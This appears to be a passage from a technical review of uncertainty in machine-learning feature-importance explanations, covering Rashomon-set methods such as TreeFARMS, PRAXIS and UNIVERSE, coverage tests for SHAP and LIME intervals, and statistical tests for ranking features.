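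Suppose the best tree scores 0.330, the margin is 5% and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf. Trees must then score at most 0.3465. If a partial tree has five leaves and its finished leaves already misclassify 30% of all records, its score will be at least 0.35 even if its other leaves make no mistakes. TreeFARMS therefore discards it and every tree that would grow from it. The algorithm also counts errors that no tree can avoid, which occur when records with identical features have different outcomes.

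The surviving trees share many branches, so TreeFARMS stores each branch once. The analyst can then compute a feature's importance in every tree and take the minimum and maximum. On data about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, two features recording how often they visited bars had the highest minimums and maximums, so all good trees relied on them. On the COMPAS recidivism data, features based on the number of previous offences had high maximums, so at least some good trees relied on them heavily.

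The sets can be enormous. With a small leaf penalty and a 15% margin, COMPAS produced $10^{12}$ trees. Xin and colleagues therefore also provide a way to sample trees at random from the stored set, and a 25% sample was usually enough to recover the range.

Ordinary resampling is a poor way to find the full set of good models. On a standard test problem called Monk 2, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones, and methods that trained trees on many subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of those trees weren't good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. A lender that retrains on 50 bootstrap samples, as in the previous section's procedure, will therefore probably underestimate how much good models can differ.

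### Faster searches

TreeFARMS often runs out of memory on datasets with many features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by accepting a small risk of missing some trees. For each question it considers splitting the records on, the PRAXIS algorithm uses a fast heuristic to build a reasonably good tree for each side. If the two trees' combined score is over the limit, PRAXIS drops the question. Otherwise, it explores both sides in detail, relaxing the limit for one side whenever it finds a better tree for the other.

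PRAXIS can lose a good tree in this way because the heuristic's trees may be worse than the best possible ones. In tests against exact methods on 22 datasets, with a 3% margin and up to five levels of questions, it found at least 98% of the good trees on average for every dataset, and often all of them. Starting with a slightly looser limit or using a stronger heuristic can reduce the losses further, but both take more time.

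| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD (also exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 65 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | did not finish | 34 hours |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | did not finish | 18 hours |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | did not finish | did not finish |

The limits were 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. These speeds make it practical to compute importance ranges for datasets of the size that lenders and hospitals use, as long as a small tree is an adequate model.

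The 98% figure is the share of trees found, but an importance range depends on only two trees, the ones that rely on the feature least and most. PRAXIS could find 99% of the set and still miss one of these. Every tree it returns is within the limit, so its range may be too narrow but not too wide. The procedure that Fisher and colleagues use for linear and kernel-based models encloses the whole class in a simpler shape, so the computed range is guaranteed to contain the true one but may be too wide.

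### Additive models

A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature, so a doctor can plot each feature's effect separately. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, find importance ranges for this class by optimisation instead of listing. In their version, each curve is a series of steps. If the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is just a list of step heights $\omega$, and the set of good models is close to an ellipsoid:

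$$(\omega-\omega_c)^{\top}Q\,(\omega-\omega_c)\le 1$$

The centre $\omega_c$ starts at the best model. The matrix $Q$ starts from the curvature of the loss there, because the loss rises slowly in directions where many alternatives fit well. The algorithm then adjusts both to make the ellipsoid as large as possible, with a heavy penalty if sampled points fall outside the true set.

For importance, Zhong and colleagues use the average size of a feature's contribution:

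$$VI_j=\sum_k \pi_{jk}\,|\omega_{jk}|$$

where $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of records on step $k$. This measures how far the feature moves predictions, not how much accuracy the model would lose without it, so the numbers aren't comparable with permutation importance. Finding the lowest value in the ellipsoid is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. The highest value is harder because of the absolute values. One solution is to try every combination of positive and negative steps and keep the largest result.

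On a diabetes dataset, with a 1% margin, glucose had the highest lower and upper ends of any feature, so even the good model that relied on it least still relied on it heavily. Body mass index and age also had high lower ends. Holding the other features' curves fixed at the centre of the ellipsoid lowered the upper ends but hardly changed the lower ends. Varying one curve at a time would therefore underestimate how important a feature can be.

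Models sampled from the same ellipsoid can show whether a detail of one model's curve also appears in other good models. One model of intensive-care patients had a sudden dip in the curve for a measure of lung function. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models and found the dip in 7,012 of them, but in some of the others the curve jumped upwards at the same point. Only about 0.01% of the records fell on that step, so it could sit at almost any height without reducing accuracy. A doctor who saw only the first model might have looked for a medical explanation for the dip.

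### Searching across model classes

A range for decision trees applies only to decision trees, but a lender choosing a model would probably also consider neural networks and boosted trees (many small trees that correct each other's errors). *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) applies a single margin to several model classes at once. CASH stands for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, which means choosing both the learning algorithm and its settings.

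They drew 8,000 random settings for each algorithm and looked for those whose models came within 5% of the best model from any class. Training a model for every setting is slow, so their search method, TruVaRImp, fits a Gaussian process to the existing results and uses it to predict the loss for untried settings. It then tests the setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about which settings might be the best and which might fall within the margin. On average across nine datasets, it identified settings within the margin more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

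Each setting yields only one trained model, so this search leaves out good models that no setting would produce. For the two credit scores, ordinary least squares would return weights close to 0.5 each and miss the equally good models with more extreme weights. The search covers more model classes than TreeFARMS but explores each less thoroughly.

On a version of COMPAS with only yes-or-no features, most of the good models were boosted trees (178), neural networks (66) and ordinary decision trees (33). Ewald and colleagues rescaled each model's importances so that its top feature scored 1. For one feature based on the number of previous offences, most of the models in the TreeFARMS set had an importance near 0 or near 1. In the set drawn from several model classes, most had an importance between 0.25 and 0.6. Much of this difference probably arises because small trees can use only some of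 several overlapping features, while larger models can spread their reliance among them.

If the reference model stays fixed, adding model classes cannot narrow the range, because every model that was good enough before is still good enough. But if the margin is relative to the best model found, adding a better class raises the standard for all the others. On the breast cancer and car evaluation datasets, the best models were so much better than the small trees TreeFARMS lists that none of those trees fell within the margin. An analyst who computed the range from trees alone would then be describing models that a lender looking for accuracy would never use. Ewald and colleagues did not test how their results depend on the 5% margin.

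### From ranges to clouds

Two separate ranges can't show how the importances of two features are related. In the example with two credit scores, each score's importance ranges from 0.01 to 1.75, but in every good model at least one of them has an importance of 0.5 or more. When one score has an importance of 0.01, the other has 1.75.

A variable importance cloud, which Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2020, keeps this information. It represents each model in the Rashomon set as a point whose coordinates are the importances of all the features in that model. For the two credit scores, the cloud is a curve that runs from (0.01, 1.75) through (0.5, 0.5) to (1.75, 0.01). The curve shows that the scores are substitutes and that the data don't determine which matters more, so a partial order of the features would leave the two unranked.

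With more than a few features, people usually plot the cloud as a strip of dots for each feature. The strips show where most models lie, but no longer show how the importance of one feature varies with that of another. Dots may also crowd together because many trees differ only in a trivial branch, so a dense region is not evidence that the importance there is more likely to be correct.

### Averaging over datasets

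Ranges and clouds usually come from a single dataset, and another sample could give a different Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues derived a guarantee that covers this uncertainty, which requires a larger margin. The increase is

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' losses on one record and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. For a classifier tested on 1,000 records, with $\delta=0.05$, the margin would have to grow by 9 percentage points of error. Fisher and colleagues consider such bounds impractically wide and use the bootstrap instead.

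Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) show in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* how unstable the set of good models can be. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from a synthetic dataset of 124 records and listed all the good sparse trees for each. The sets ranged from ten trees to more than ten thousand. For one feature, the importance range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that good models can ignore the feature, and from the second that every good model needs it.

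Their remedy is to average over the bootstrap samples. For each sample $b$, the analyst finds the Rashomon set $\mathcal R_b$ and calculates the share of its models in which feature $j$ has an importance $\phi_j$ of at most $k$. The Rashomon Importance Distribution is the average of these shares over $B$ samples:

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\ \phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|\mathcal R_b|}$$

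Repeating this for every $k$ gives a full distribution, from which the analyst can read off a median or an interval.

Each bootstrap sample counts equally, however many models it produces. Suppose three samples give sets of 10, 100 and 10,000 trees, and 9, 50 and 1,000 of these rely on savings. The shares are 90%, 50% and 10%, which average 50%. Pooling all the trees would give only about 10%, because the largest set would dominate. Equal weighting prevents this, but it makes each tree in the smallest set count 1,000 times as much as each tree in the largest. The result describes good models across plausible datasets, and turning it into a probability about the world requires more assumptions.

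The main assumption is that a model whose loss is close to that of the true process also gives each feature nearly the same importance as that process does. This holds in the limit, but importance can converge very slowly when features are correlated. Keeping the importance of the first credit score within 0.05 of its true value of 0.5 would require a loss margin of about 0.006%.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic processes with 28 features in total. For each feature, they computed an interval from one training dataset, then generated 500 new datasets and calculated how much the true process relied on the feature in each. The intervals contained 95% of these values. The alternatives, bootstrapping a single model and taking a cloud from one dataset, each missed almost every value for at least one feature.

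The match with the usual 95% level is a coincidence, because the intervals follow the box-plot rule, which extends them past each quartile by 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. For a normal distribution, they would contain over 99% of the values. The result is evidence that the method works well on these four processes, but it doesn't establish that an analyst can choose a confidence level and get intervals that achieve it. The intervals were also more repeatable than plain ranges and clouds. Across 50 fresh datasets from each noisy process, their median overlap was 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.55 for the other two.

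### The HIV gene

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict how actively HIV-infected cells produce the virus's RNA. From 74,031 cells, they selected 14,614, half with high levels of this RNA and half with low, and kept the 100 most predictive variables. The gene LINC00486 ranked highest. Its importance was above zero in 78.4% of the good trees, averaged over 738 bootstrap samples. No earlier research had linked it to HIV, although it can strengthen infection by the Epstein–Barr virus. Three other genes highlighted by the method already had known links to HIV.

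The number of bootstrap samples comes from a formula. To estimate a share to within $t$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the analyst needs

$$B\ge\frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For $t=0.05$ and 95% confidence, this is $200\times\ln 40$, or 738 after rounding up, as the paper states. The paper's other example wrongly gives 471 samples for an error of 0.075 with 90% confidence. The formula requires 267 samples at 90% confidence and 471 at 99%.

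The formula covers only the error from using 738 bootstrap samples instead of infinitely many. With 95% confidence, infinitely many would give a share between 73.4% and 83.4%. The formula also applies to only one gene at a time. Keeping the error within 5 percentage points for all 100 variables at once, with the same confidence, would take 1,659 samples. More seriously, all the cells came from two donors, so resampling them can't show how much the result would vary between people.

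In 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, the plain importance range for LINC00486 included zero. Donnelly and colleagues treat this as a failure of the range, because it can't distinguish an important gene from an unimportant one. But it also means that nearly every sample had at least one good tree that didn't rely on the gene. They describe their analysis as evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models", which is too strong, because most good trees rely on it but in few samples do all of them. That is still a sensible reason to test LINC00486 in the laboratory before the other genes.

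Finding hundreds of Rashomon sets used to be slow. At the speeds Heile and colleagues report for COMPAS, 738 runs would take about 13 hours with TreeFARMS and just over a minute with PRAXIS.

### Features that nobody measured

All these methods assume that the data include the features that matter. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) shows how misleading this assumption can be, using credit data from the company FICO. The share of a customer's accounts with an outstanding balance seemed clearly important when it was the only feature available, but its importance interval included zero after the researchers added other features. Adding an unmeasured feature such as income could have the same effect on any feature that still looks important.

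Their method, UNIVERSE, bounds a feature's importance in the ideal model, which also uses the missing information. Suppose the missing feature is whether an applicant's income is high or low. The ideal model then amounts to two models that use only the measured features, one for each income group. Neither is necessarily the best model for all applicants together, but each should predict reasonably well for them. If the analyst can specify a loss $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ that neither model exceeds on the full data, both belong to the Rashomon set with that limit, and the set's importance range includes the feature's importance in both.

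The feature's importance in the ideal model is an average over the two groups, and each group may differ from the full population. The analyst must therefore also assume a limit $\tau_j$ on how much the importance in either model could differ between its own group and everyone else. The final bounds are

$$\Big[\min_{f\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\phi_j(f)-\tau_j-\alpha,\ \ \max_{f\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\phi_j(f)+\tau_j+\alpha\Big]$$

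where $\alpha$ allows for error in estimating importance from a finite sample. The loss limit that defines $\hat{\mathcal R}$ also needs an allowance for sampling error and another for the penalty on leaves. With 10,000 records, 10,000 good models and a 10% risk of error, the first of these adds about 2.4 percentage points.

To test the bounds, Donnelly and colleagues split each of four real datasets in two and trained a separate small tree on each half. They replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions and hid which half each record came from. The bounds contained the true importance more often than the intended 80% of the time on all four datasets. Without the corrections, the bounds on the COMPAS data would have contained it far less than 80% of the time. The researchers supplied the correct values of $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ and $\tau_j$, which a lender would have to guess,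 so the tests confirm only that the method works when its two assumptions are right.

The most practical use is therefore to vary the assumptions and see when a conclusion fails. In the FICO data, every near-optimal tree relied on the External Risk Estimate, a score that lenders often buy from outside agencies. The best tree misclassified 29% of applicants. With $\tau_j$ set to zero, the lower bound for the score's importance reached zero once $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ was 32%, and with a larger $\tau_j$ it reached zero at a smaller $\epsilon_{\text{unobs}}$. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features "could easily replace" the score. The analysis supports only the weaker claim that the data can't rule out such a replacement. A lender would still have to collect a candidate feature, such as income, and check whether models that use it predict as well without the score.

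## Testing whether the intervals can be trusted

Donnelly and colleagues could check their bounds because they had generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the right answer. Every kind of interval needs a similar check because the formulas rely on assumptions, such as normal errors, that are rarely exactly true. A coverage test measures how much this affects the intervals.

### Running a coverage test

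1. Choose the value that the interval should contain, such as the attribution SHAP would give for this model with unlimited sampling.
2. Obtain a reference for that value. With few features, an exact calculation may be possible. Otherwise, use a much longer run.
3. Compute intervals for many cases, with the settings intended for real use.
4. Count how many intervals contain their reference.
5. Compare this share with the nominal level (95% for a 95% interval), overall and within groups of cases.

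A noisy reference makes the intervals' coverage look lower than it is. If the reference run uses the same number of samples as the runs behind the intervals, intervals with true 95% coverage will appear to have only 83%. Using 100 times as many samples for the reference almost removes the problem.

The measured coverage also has a margin of error. If the true coverage is 95%, the margin is about ±1.4 percentage points with 1,000 independent cases and ±4.3 with 100. Ten attributions for each of 100 applicants don't count as 1,000 independent cases, because errors within one explanation tend to be correlated.

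Step 5 includes groups because 95% coverage overall could mean 99% for nine-tenths of applicants and 59% for the rest. Standard conformal methods guarantee coverage only on average over cases. Partly for this reason, Chandy and colleagues designed their intervals to vary with a patient's characteristics.

A failed test can also suggest a correction. If coverage is 88% and the errors are roughly normal, making every interval 26% wider should raise coverage to 95%. The analyst should confirm this on new cases.

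Some papers use weaker tests. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) checks whether interval width correlates with variation across models retrained on bootstrap samples. As with CXPlain, such a correlation doesn't test coverage. Chugh and colleagues present EAGLE's narrow 90% intervals as an advantage, but narrow intervals are an advantage only if they still contain the right value 90% of the time.

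### An accurate interval for a misleading slope

Suppose a model has one input and the output $f(x)=x^3-x$, and we want to explain its prediction at $x=0$. A simple version of LIME draws perturbations from a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation $\sigma$, weights them equally and fits a straight line. With unlimited perturbations, the slope of the line is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[x f(x)]}{\mathbb E[x^2]}=3\sigma^2-1$$

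The table shows typical 95% intervals for runs of 10,000 perturbations, based on how much the slope really varies between runs.

| Neighbourhood ($\sigma$) | Long-run slope | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.73 | −0.74 to −0.72 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.87 to 2.13 |

Both kinds of interval pass a coverage test, since each contains its own long-run slope in 95% of runs. Yet one implies that the output falls as $x$ rises, and the other implies that it increases. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.375, while raising it from 0 to 1.5 increases the output by 1.875. The line with a slope of 2 predicts an increase of 1 for the smaller change, so even the direction is wrong. More perturbations would narrow both intervals without correcting this, as Slack and colleagues prove for their method in general.

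Misfit can also make intervals miss the long-run slope too often. The usual regression formula, which BayesLIME shares, assumes here that the line's errors are equally large everywhere, but they are much larger far from 0, where perturbations have the most influence on the slope. The formula's intervals would be 38% as wide as those in the table and would contain the long-run slope about 54% of the time. BayesLIME's coverage was much closer to 95% in Slack and colleagues' tests, probably in part because it uses yes-or-no features. With such features, the formula gives the right variance despite the misfit if each feature keeps its value in half the perturbations and all perturbations have equal weight.

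### What each interval can be tested against

An analyst can compare an interval with the value its procedure would converge to if run long enough, with the model's behaviour when its inputs change, or with the process that generated the data. An interval that passes one of these tests may fail the others.

| Kind of interval | Long-run answer | Model's behaviour | Process behind the data |
|---|---|---|---|
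| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP, repeated runs | Run the explainer far longer | Change inputs and compare | Not a fair test, because the model is fixed |
| Bootstrapped background | Use the whole comparison group | Change inputs and compare | Not a fair test, because the model is fixed |
| Retrained models | Retrain many times on fresh simulated data | Not a fair test, because the interval describes many models | Simulation only |
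| Importance range | List every good model, if the class is small enough | Check that other good models in the class fall inside | Simulation only |

Importance ranges have no nominal level, so the test is whether they contain the right value at all.

Molnar and colleagues report how often intervals for retrained models cover the long-run answer, and they note that these figures don't measure coverage of the true process. They also prove that if a learning algorithm's predictions are right on average, its partial dependence is too. For permutation importance, the proof requires squared-error loss and replacement values that are plausible given the other features. Ordinary shuffling doesn't meet the second condition when features are correlated.

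### Checking attributions against the model

Researchers can test an attribution without knowing the correct one by changing an input and seeing how the model responds. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) built several checks on this idea in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then explained predictions with SHAP and LIME and shifted the features by a fixed amount.

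| Failure | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature doesn't move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Effects of the top two features are out of proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| A feature with almost no attribution still matters | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |

The rankings are therefore much more reliable than the sizes of the numbers. But some failures occur because the test doesn't match the explainer. Suppose a model is $2x_1+x_2$, the background average is 0 for both features, and an applicant has $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=1$. The exact SHAP attributions are 0.2 and 1, yet adding 1 to each feature moves the prediction by 2 and 1. SHAP fails the check even though the attributions are correct, because they measure the effect of the applicant's difference from the background. A fairer check for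 SHAP would replace each feature with background values.

These checks use single attributions, but an analyst could restrict them to pairs of features whose intervals don't overlap. Sampling noise would then explain few of the remaining failures.

### Uncertainty near the decision boundary

GPEC, which Hill and colleagues first released in 2022, measures the similarity between cases by sampling points on the model's decision boundary, where the predicted probability is exactly 0.5. For two such points $m$ and $m'$, the similarity is

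$$\exp\left(-\lambda\, d_{\text{geo}}(m,m')\right)$$

where $d_{\text{geo}}$ is the distance along the boundary and $\lambda$ sets how fast similarity falls. A winding boundary makes this distance longer than a straight line. To compare two cases, GPEC averages the similarities between boundary points, giving the most weight to points near each case. It uses the result as the kernel of its Gaussian process and adds the explainer's own variance, which can come from BayesLIME, BayesSHAP, CXPlain or repeated runs.

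Hill and colleagues compared GPEC with those three methods used alone. In maps of uncertainty for models with two features, GPEC's estimates rose near complicated stretches of boundary, while the others were fairly uniform. They also trained tree models with increasing penalties on complexity, expecting uncertainty to fall as the models became simpler. On German Credit, the averages were:

| Method | No penalty | Penalty 5 | Penalty 10 |
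|---|---|---|---|
| GPEC | 2.665 | 1.747 | 0.250 |
| BayesLIME | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| BayesSHAP | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| CXPlain | 0.00017 | 0.00011 | 0.00043 |

The methods use different scales, so only the trend within each row is meaningful. GPEC's estimate fell by 91% and BayesLIME's by 47%. On handwritten digits, with a penalty on a neural network's weights, the estimates from GPEC, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP all fell by roughly two-thirds. Once trained, GPEC handled 100 cases from census data in 0.11 seconds, compared with 91 seconds for BayesLIME and 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. GPEC works only for classifiers, and its accuracy depends on how well it samples the decision boundary.

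The comparison shows that GPEC responds to complexity, as its kernel is designed to do, but it doesn't test whether explanations differ more where GPEC reports high uncertainty. Hill and colleagues could have tested this by hiding the explanations for some cases, predicting an interval for each, and counting how many intervals contained the hidden attribution.

In their study of additive attributions, Madaan and colleagues found that attributions varied more between repeated runs when several boundary points were almost equally close to a case, apparently because each run sampled a different mix of those points. They therefore predict that a case will be stable only if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% further away than the nearest. This rule identified between 77% and 97% of the stable cases across two explainers and two datasets.

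They also found that explanations varied more for more complex models. On the diabetes data, their measure of complexity, which counts nearby boundary points, had a correlation of 0.84 with the spread of explanations. But with only five models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.99.

The study measures how much explanations vary but has no independent reference for checking whether they are correct. This matters for its proposed change to LIME, which is to sample more widely along features that are important at the nearest boundary point. On the diabetes data, the change reduced the top feature's standard deviation from 0.011 to 0.0092. But it also changed the neighbourhood, and in the cubic example a different neighbourhood reversed the sign of the slope. The new explanations may therefore be more stable estimates of a different quantity.

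### Accurate models that misstate the data

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about real outcomes. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

To see how often this would mislead, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 records each from known formulas. The datasets differed in number of features, correlation, curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they tuned several kinds of model, explained the best one and gave the explanation two scores. The direction score is the share of tests in which changing a feature moved its attribution and the true outcome the same way, so guessing would score about 0.5. The strength score is the correlation between the explainer's ranking of features for the model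 and its ranking for the true formula.

Both explainers had high average scores but did much worse on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score both fell to about 0.5, which made LIME's directions little better than guesses. Increasing SHAP's background from 500 to 2,000 records made no significant difference, so sampling noise was not the main cause. An interval that covers only sampling noise would not reveal these errors.

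More accurate models did better, with SHAP's direction score rising by about 0.10 for each 5-point rise in accuracy. But models with nearly the same accuracy could rank features very differently. Wang and colleagues call high accuracy "necessary but insufficient" for an explanation to match the data.

In 27 of the 81 test datasets, those with the highest correlation setting, one feature is an exact copy of another. No method could work out from such data how the true formula divides the effect between the two, so some of the worst scores may reflect an impossible task. Real datasets rarely contain exact copies, but they often contain nearly interchangeable features.

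Disagreement between good models about feature rankings was a useful warning sign. Wang and colleagues took ten models per dataset, all within 3 percentage points of the best accuracy, and measured how well their feature rankings agreed. This agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with SHAP's strength score and 0.70 with LIME's. The correlations for direction were lower, at 0.33 and 0.22. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging strength. A lender can calculate ranking agreement without knowing the true process, but ten models may agree because they share the same error.

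It is unclear whether averaging the ten explanations helps. The paper's main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction score, but its appendix reports a significant fall. According to both, averaging did not remove the worst failures.

### Signs of failure

An interval that narrows while the attribution still depends on the explainer's settings is a warning sign. To check for this, the analyst can halve and double LIME's kernel width, or use another reasonable background dataset, and see whether the new attribution falls outside the old interval. Stability alone doesn't show that an interval can be trusted, since K-Means backgrounds made SHAP's explanations more repeatable but moved them further from those computed with the full background.

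Another warning sign is an interval that keeps narrowing as the analyst trains more models on the same records. The Nadeau–Bengio correction only partly solves this problem.

Filling in missing values can create false precision in a similar way. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) removed up to 40% of the values from synthetic datasets, filled the gaps and computed intervals from retrained models. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked whether the intervals contained the average result of 10,000 runs without missing values. Filling each gap only once made the intervals too narrow, because the guesses were treated as real measurements. Coverage was especially poor for permutation importance and SHAP when the gaps were filled with each feature's average.

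Multiple imputation fills in the missing values several times with different plausible values and adds the variation between the filled-in versions to the margin of error. It usually brought coverage closer to 95%, and sometimes gave higher coverage than complete data, probably because its intervals were wider. Filling in missing values may distort a model's attributions without making the model much less accurate. With 40% of the values missing from a wine dataset, filling in averages raised the squared error only from 0.41 to 0.48 but sharply reduced the apparent importance of alcohol, the top feature.

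A range can also be too wide to be informative. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. A range from first to eleventh may well contain the true rank, but it can't establish that the feature is in the top half. Such wide ranges were exceptions, since the average feature's rank varied by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. Reporting width alongside coverage shows which ranges are informative.

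Someone who controls a model can mislead perturbation-based explainers by making the model behave differently on artificial records than on real ones, and reporting an interval does not prevent this.

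## Turning intervals into statements a reader can use

Most readers want to know which features mattered most, and even trustworthy intervals don't directly show this. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, point out that people often base decisions on a feature's rank rather than its value, partly because ranks have no units and are easy to compare between methods. Ranks depend on how features compare with each other, and checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them.

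### Comparing features in pairs

Suppose the toy lender has 20 background customers. Ten have small loans and good savings, and the other ten, like Alice, have large loans and low savings. Each row below comes from drawing 20 customers from this group with replacement and recalculating Alice's two SHAP attributions.

| Customers with small loans and good savings | Large loan | Low savings | Difference |
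|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The loan's attribution runs from 0.12 to 0.28 and that of savings from 0.09 to 0.21, so the ranges overlap heavily. Yet the loan has the larger attribution in every resample. Customers who resemble Alice contribute nothing to either attribution, so a resample with many of them lowers both at once. The variance of the difference is

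$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i-\phi_j)=\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)+\operatorname{Var}(\phi_j)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_i,\phi_j)$$

and separate intervals ignore the last term. Here, an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.07, which excludes zero. If two 95% intervals don't overlap and the errors are roughly normal, the interval for the difference always excludes zero. An analyst can therefore rank two features whose intervals are separate, but needs a paired test when they overlap.

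For global importance, Neuhof and Benjamini calculate the difference between two features' importance on each record and run a paired t-test on these differences. With 16 features there are 120 pairs, so some tests would probably give a false result by chance. Holm's procedure, a standard correction, tightens the thresholds to keep the chance of any false ordering below 5%. The significant differences then limit the ranks each feature could have. If two features are significantly more important than savings and ten are significantly less important, savings ranks somewhere from third to sixth. The features that could rank third or better form a set that contains the true top three with 95% confidence, though the set may have more than three members.

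Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrapping the ranks produced intervals that missed the true ranks far too often in some simulations. Their own intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, against a target of 90%, so they are wider than necessary. The same calculation works for one applicant if each row holds the attributions against one background record. It needs more care with models retrained on overlapping samples, because the t-test assumes independent rows.

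Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid testing every pair. They compare the largest attribution with all the others, then the second largest with those below it, and stop at the first comparison that fails. When the runner-up is the closest rival, first place holds at the 5% level if

$$\frac{\phi_1-\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1+\sigma_2^2/n_2}}>1.96$$

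where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one sampled contribution and $n$ is the number of samples. They applied the method to SHAP explanations of 30 German Credit cases. At the 5% level, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of samples that each feature needs:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\phi_1-\phi_2}\right)^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$$

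If both standard deviations are 0.2, it takes about 120 samples to resolve a gap of 0.05 and about 3,100 to resolve a gap of 0.01. A lender may reasonably leave a gap as small as 0.01 unresolved. It can't keep adding samples until an ordinary test shows a significant difference, because each repeated test adds another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker either use a test designed for repeated use as samples accumulate or discard the samples from a failed comparison and draw new ones. Their guarantees cover only the explainer's sampling noise.

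### Robust groups in tree models

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, by Zhu and colleagues, applies similar comparisons to uncertainty in the model itself. It keeps a decision tree's questions fixed and varies the outputs of its leaves. Suppose 20 of the 50 training records in a leaf defaulted, so the leaf predicts a risk of 0.40. Adding two virtual records with unknown outcomes gives a range from 20/52 to 22/52, or 0.38 to 0.42. In a leaf with only five records, two of them defaults, the range would be 0.29 to 0.57.

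Each SHAP attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf values:

$$\phi_i=\sum_\ell a_{i\ell}\,w_\ell$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the output of leaf $\ell$. The weight $a_{i\ell}$ depends on the tree's questions, the case and the background, but not on the leaf values. The analyst chooses a total number of virtual records, such as two. To find each end of the interval, an algorithm chooses the leaves and outcomes for these records that move the attribution furthest in that direction. This pessimistic version needs no retraining. An averaging version spreads the records at random and gives narrower intervals.

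Zhu and colleagues explain a decision tree's predictions for two patients in a diabetes dataset. The table gives the absolute values of the attributions, with two virtual records under the pessimistic version. "Pedigree" is a score for family history of diabetes.

| Feature | Patient 1 (predicted non-diabetic) | Patient 2 (predicted diabetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.334 to 0.365 |
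| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.084 to 0.095 |
| Pedigree | 0.019 to 0.022 | 0.099 to 0.114 |
| Age | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.027 to 0.034 |

For the first patient, glucose and BMI form a robust top-k set with k = 2, so both stay above every other feature, whichever of the two ranks first. For the second, glucose clearly ranks first. Pedigree ranks slightly ahead of BMI, which counts against the diabetic prediction.

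The overlap for the first patient doesn't prove that BMI can overtake glucose, because the top of BMI's interval and the bottom of glucose's may require different leaf values. BMI could lead by at most about 0.002, and might never lead. Zhu and colleagues explain that a proper test would compare both features under the same leaf values, using the weights $a_{i\ell}-a_{j\ell}$, but they leave this to future work. Under the averaging version, the two intervals don't overlap and glucose comes first.

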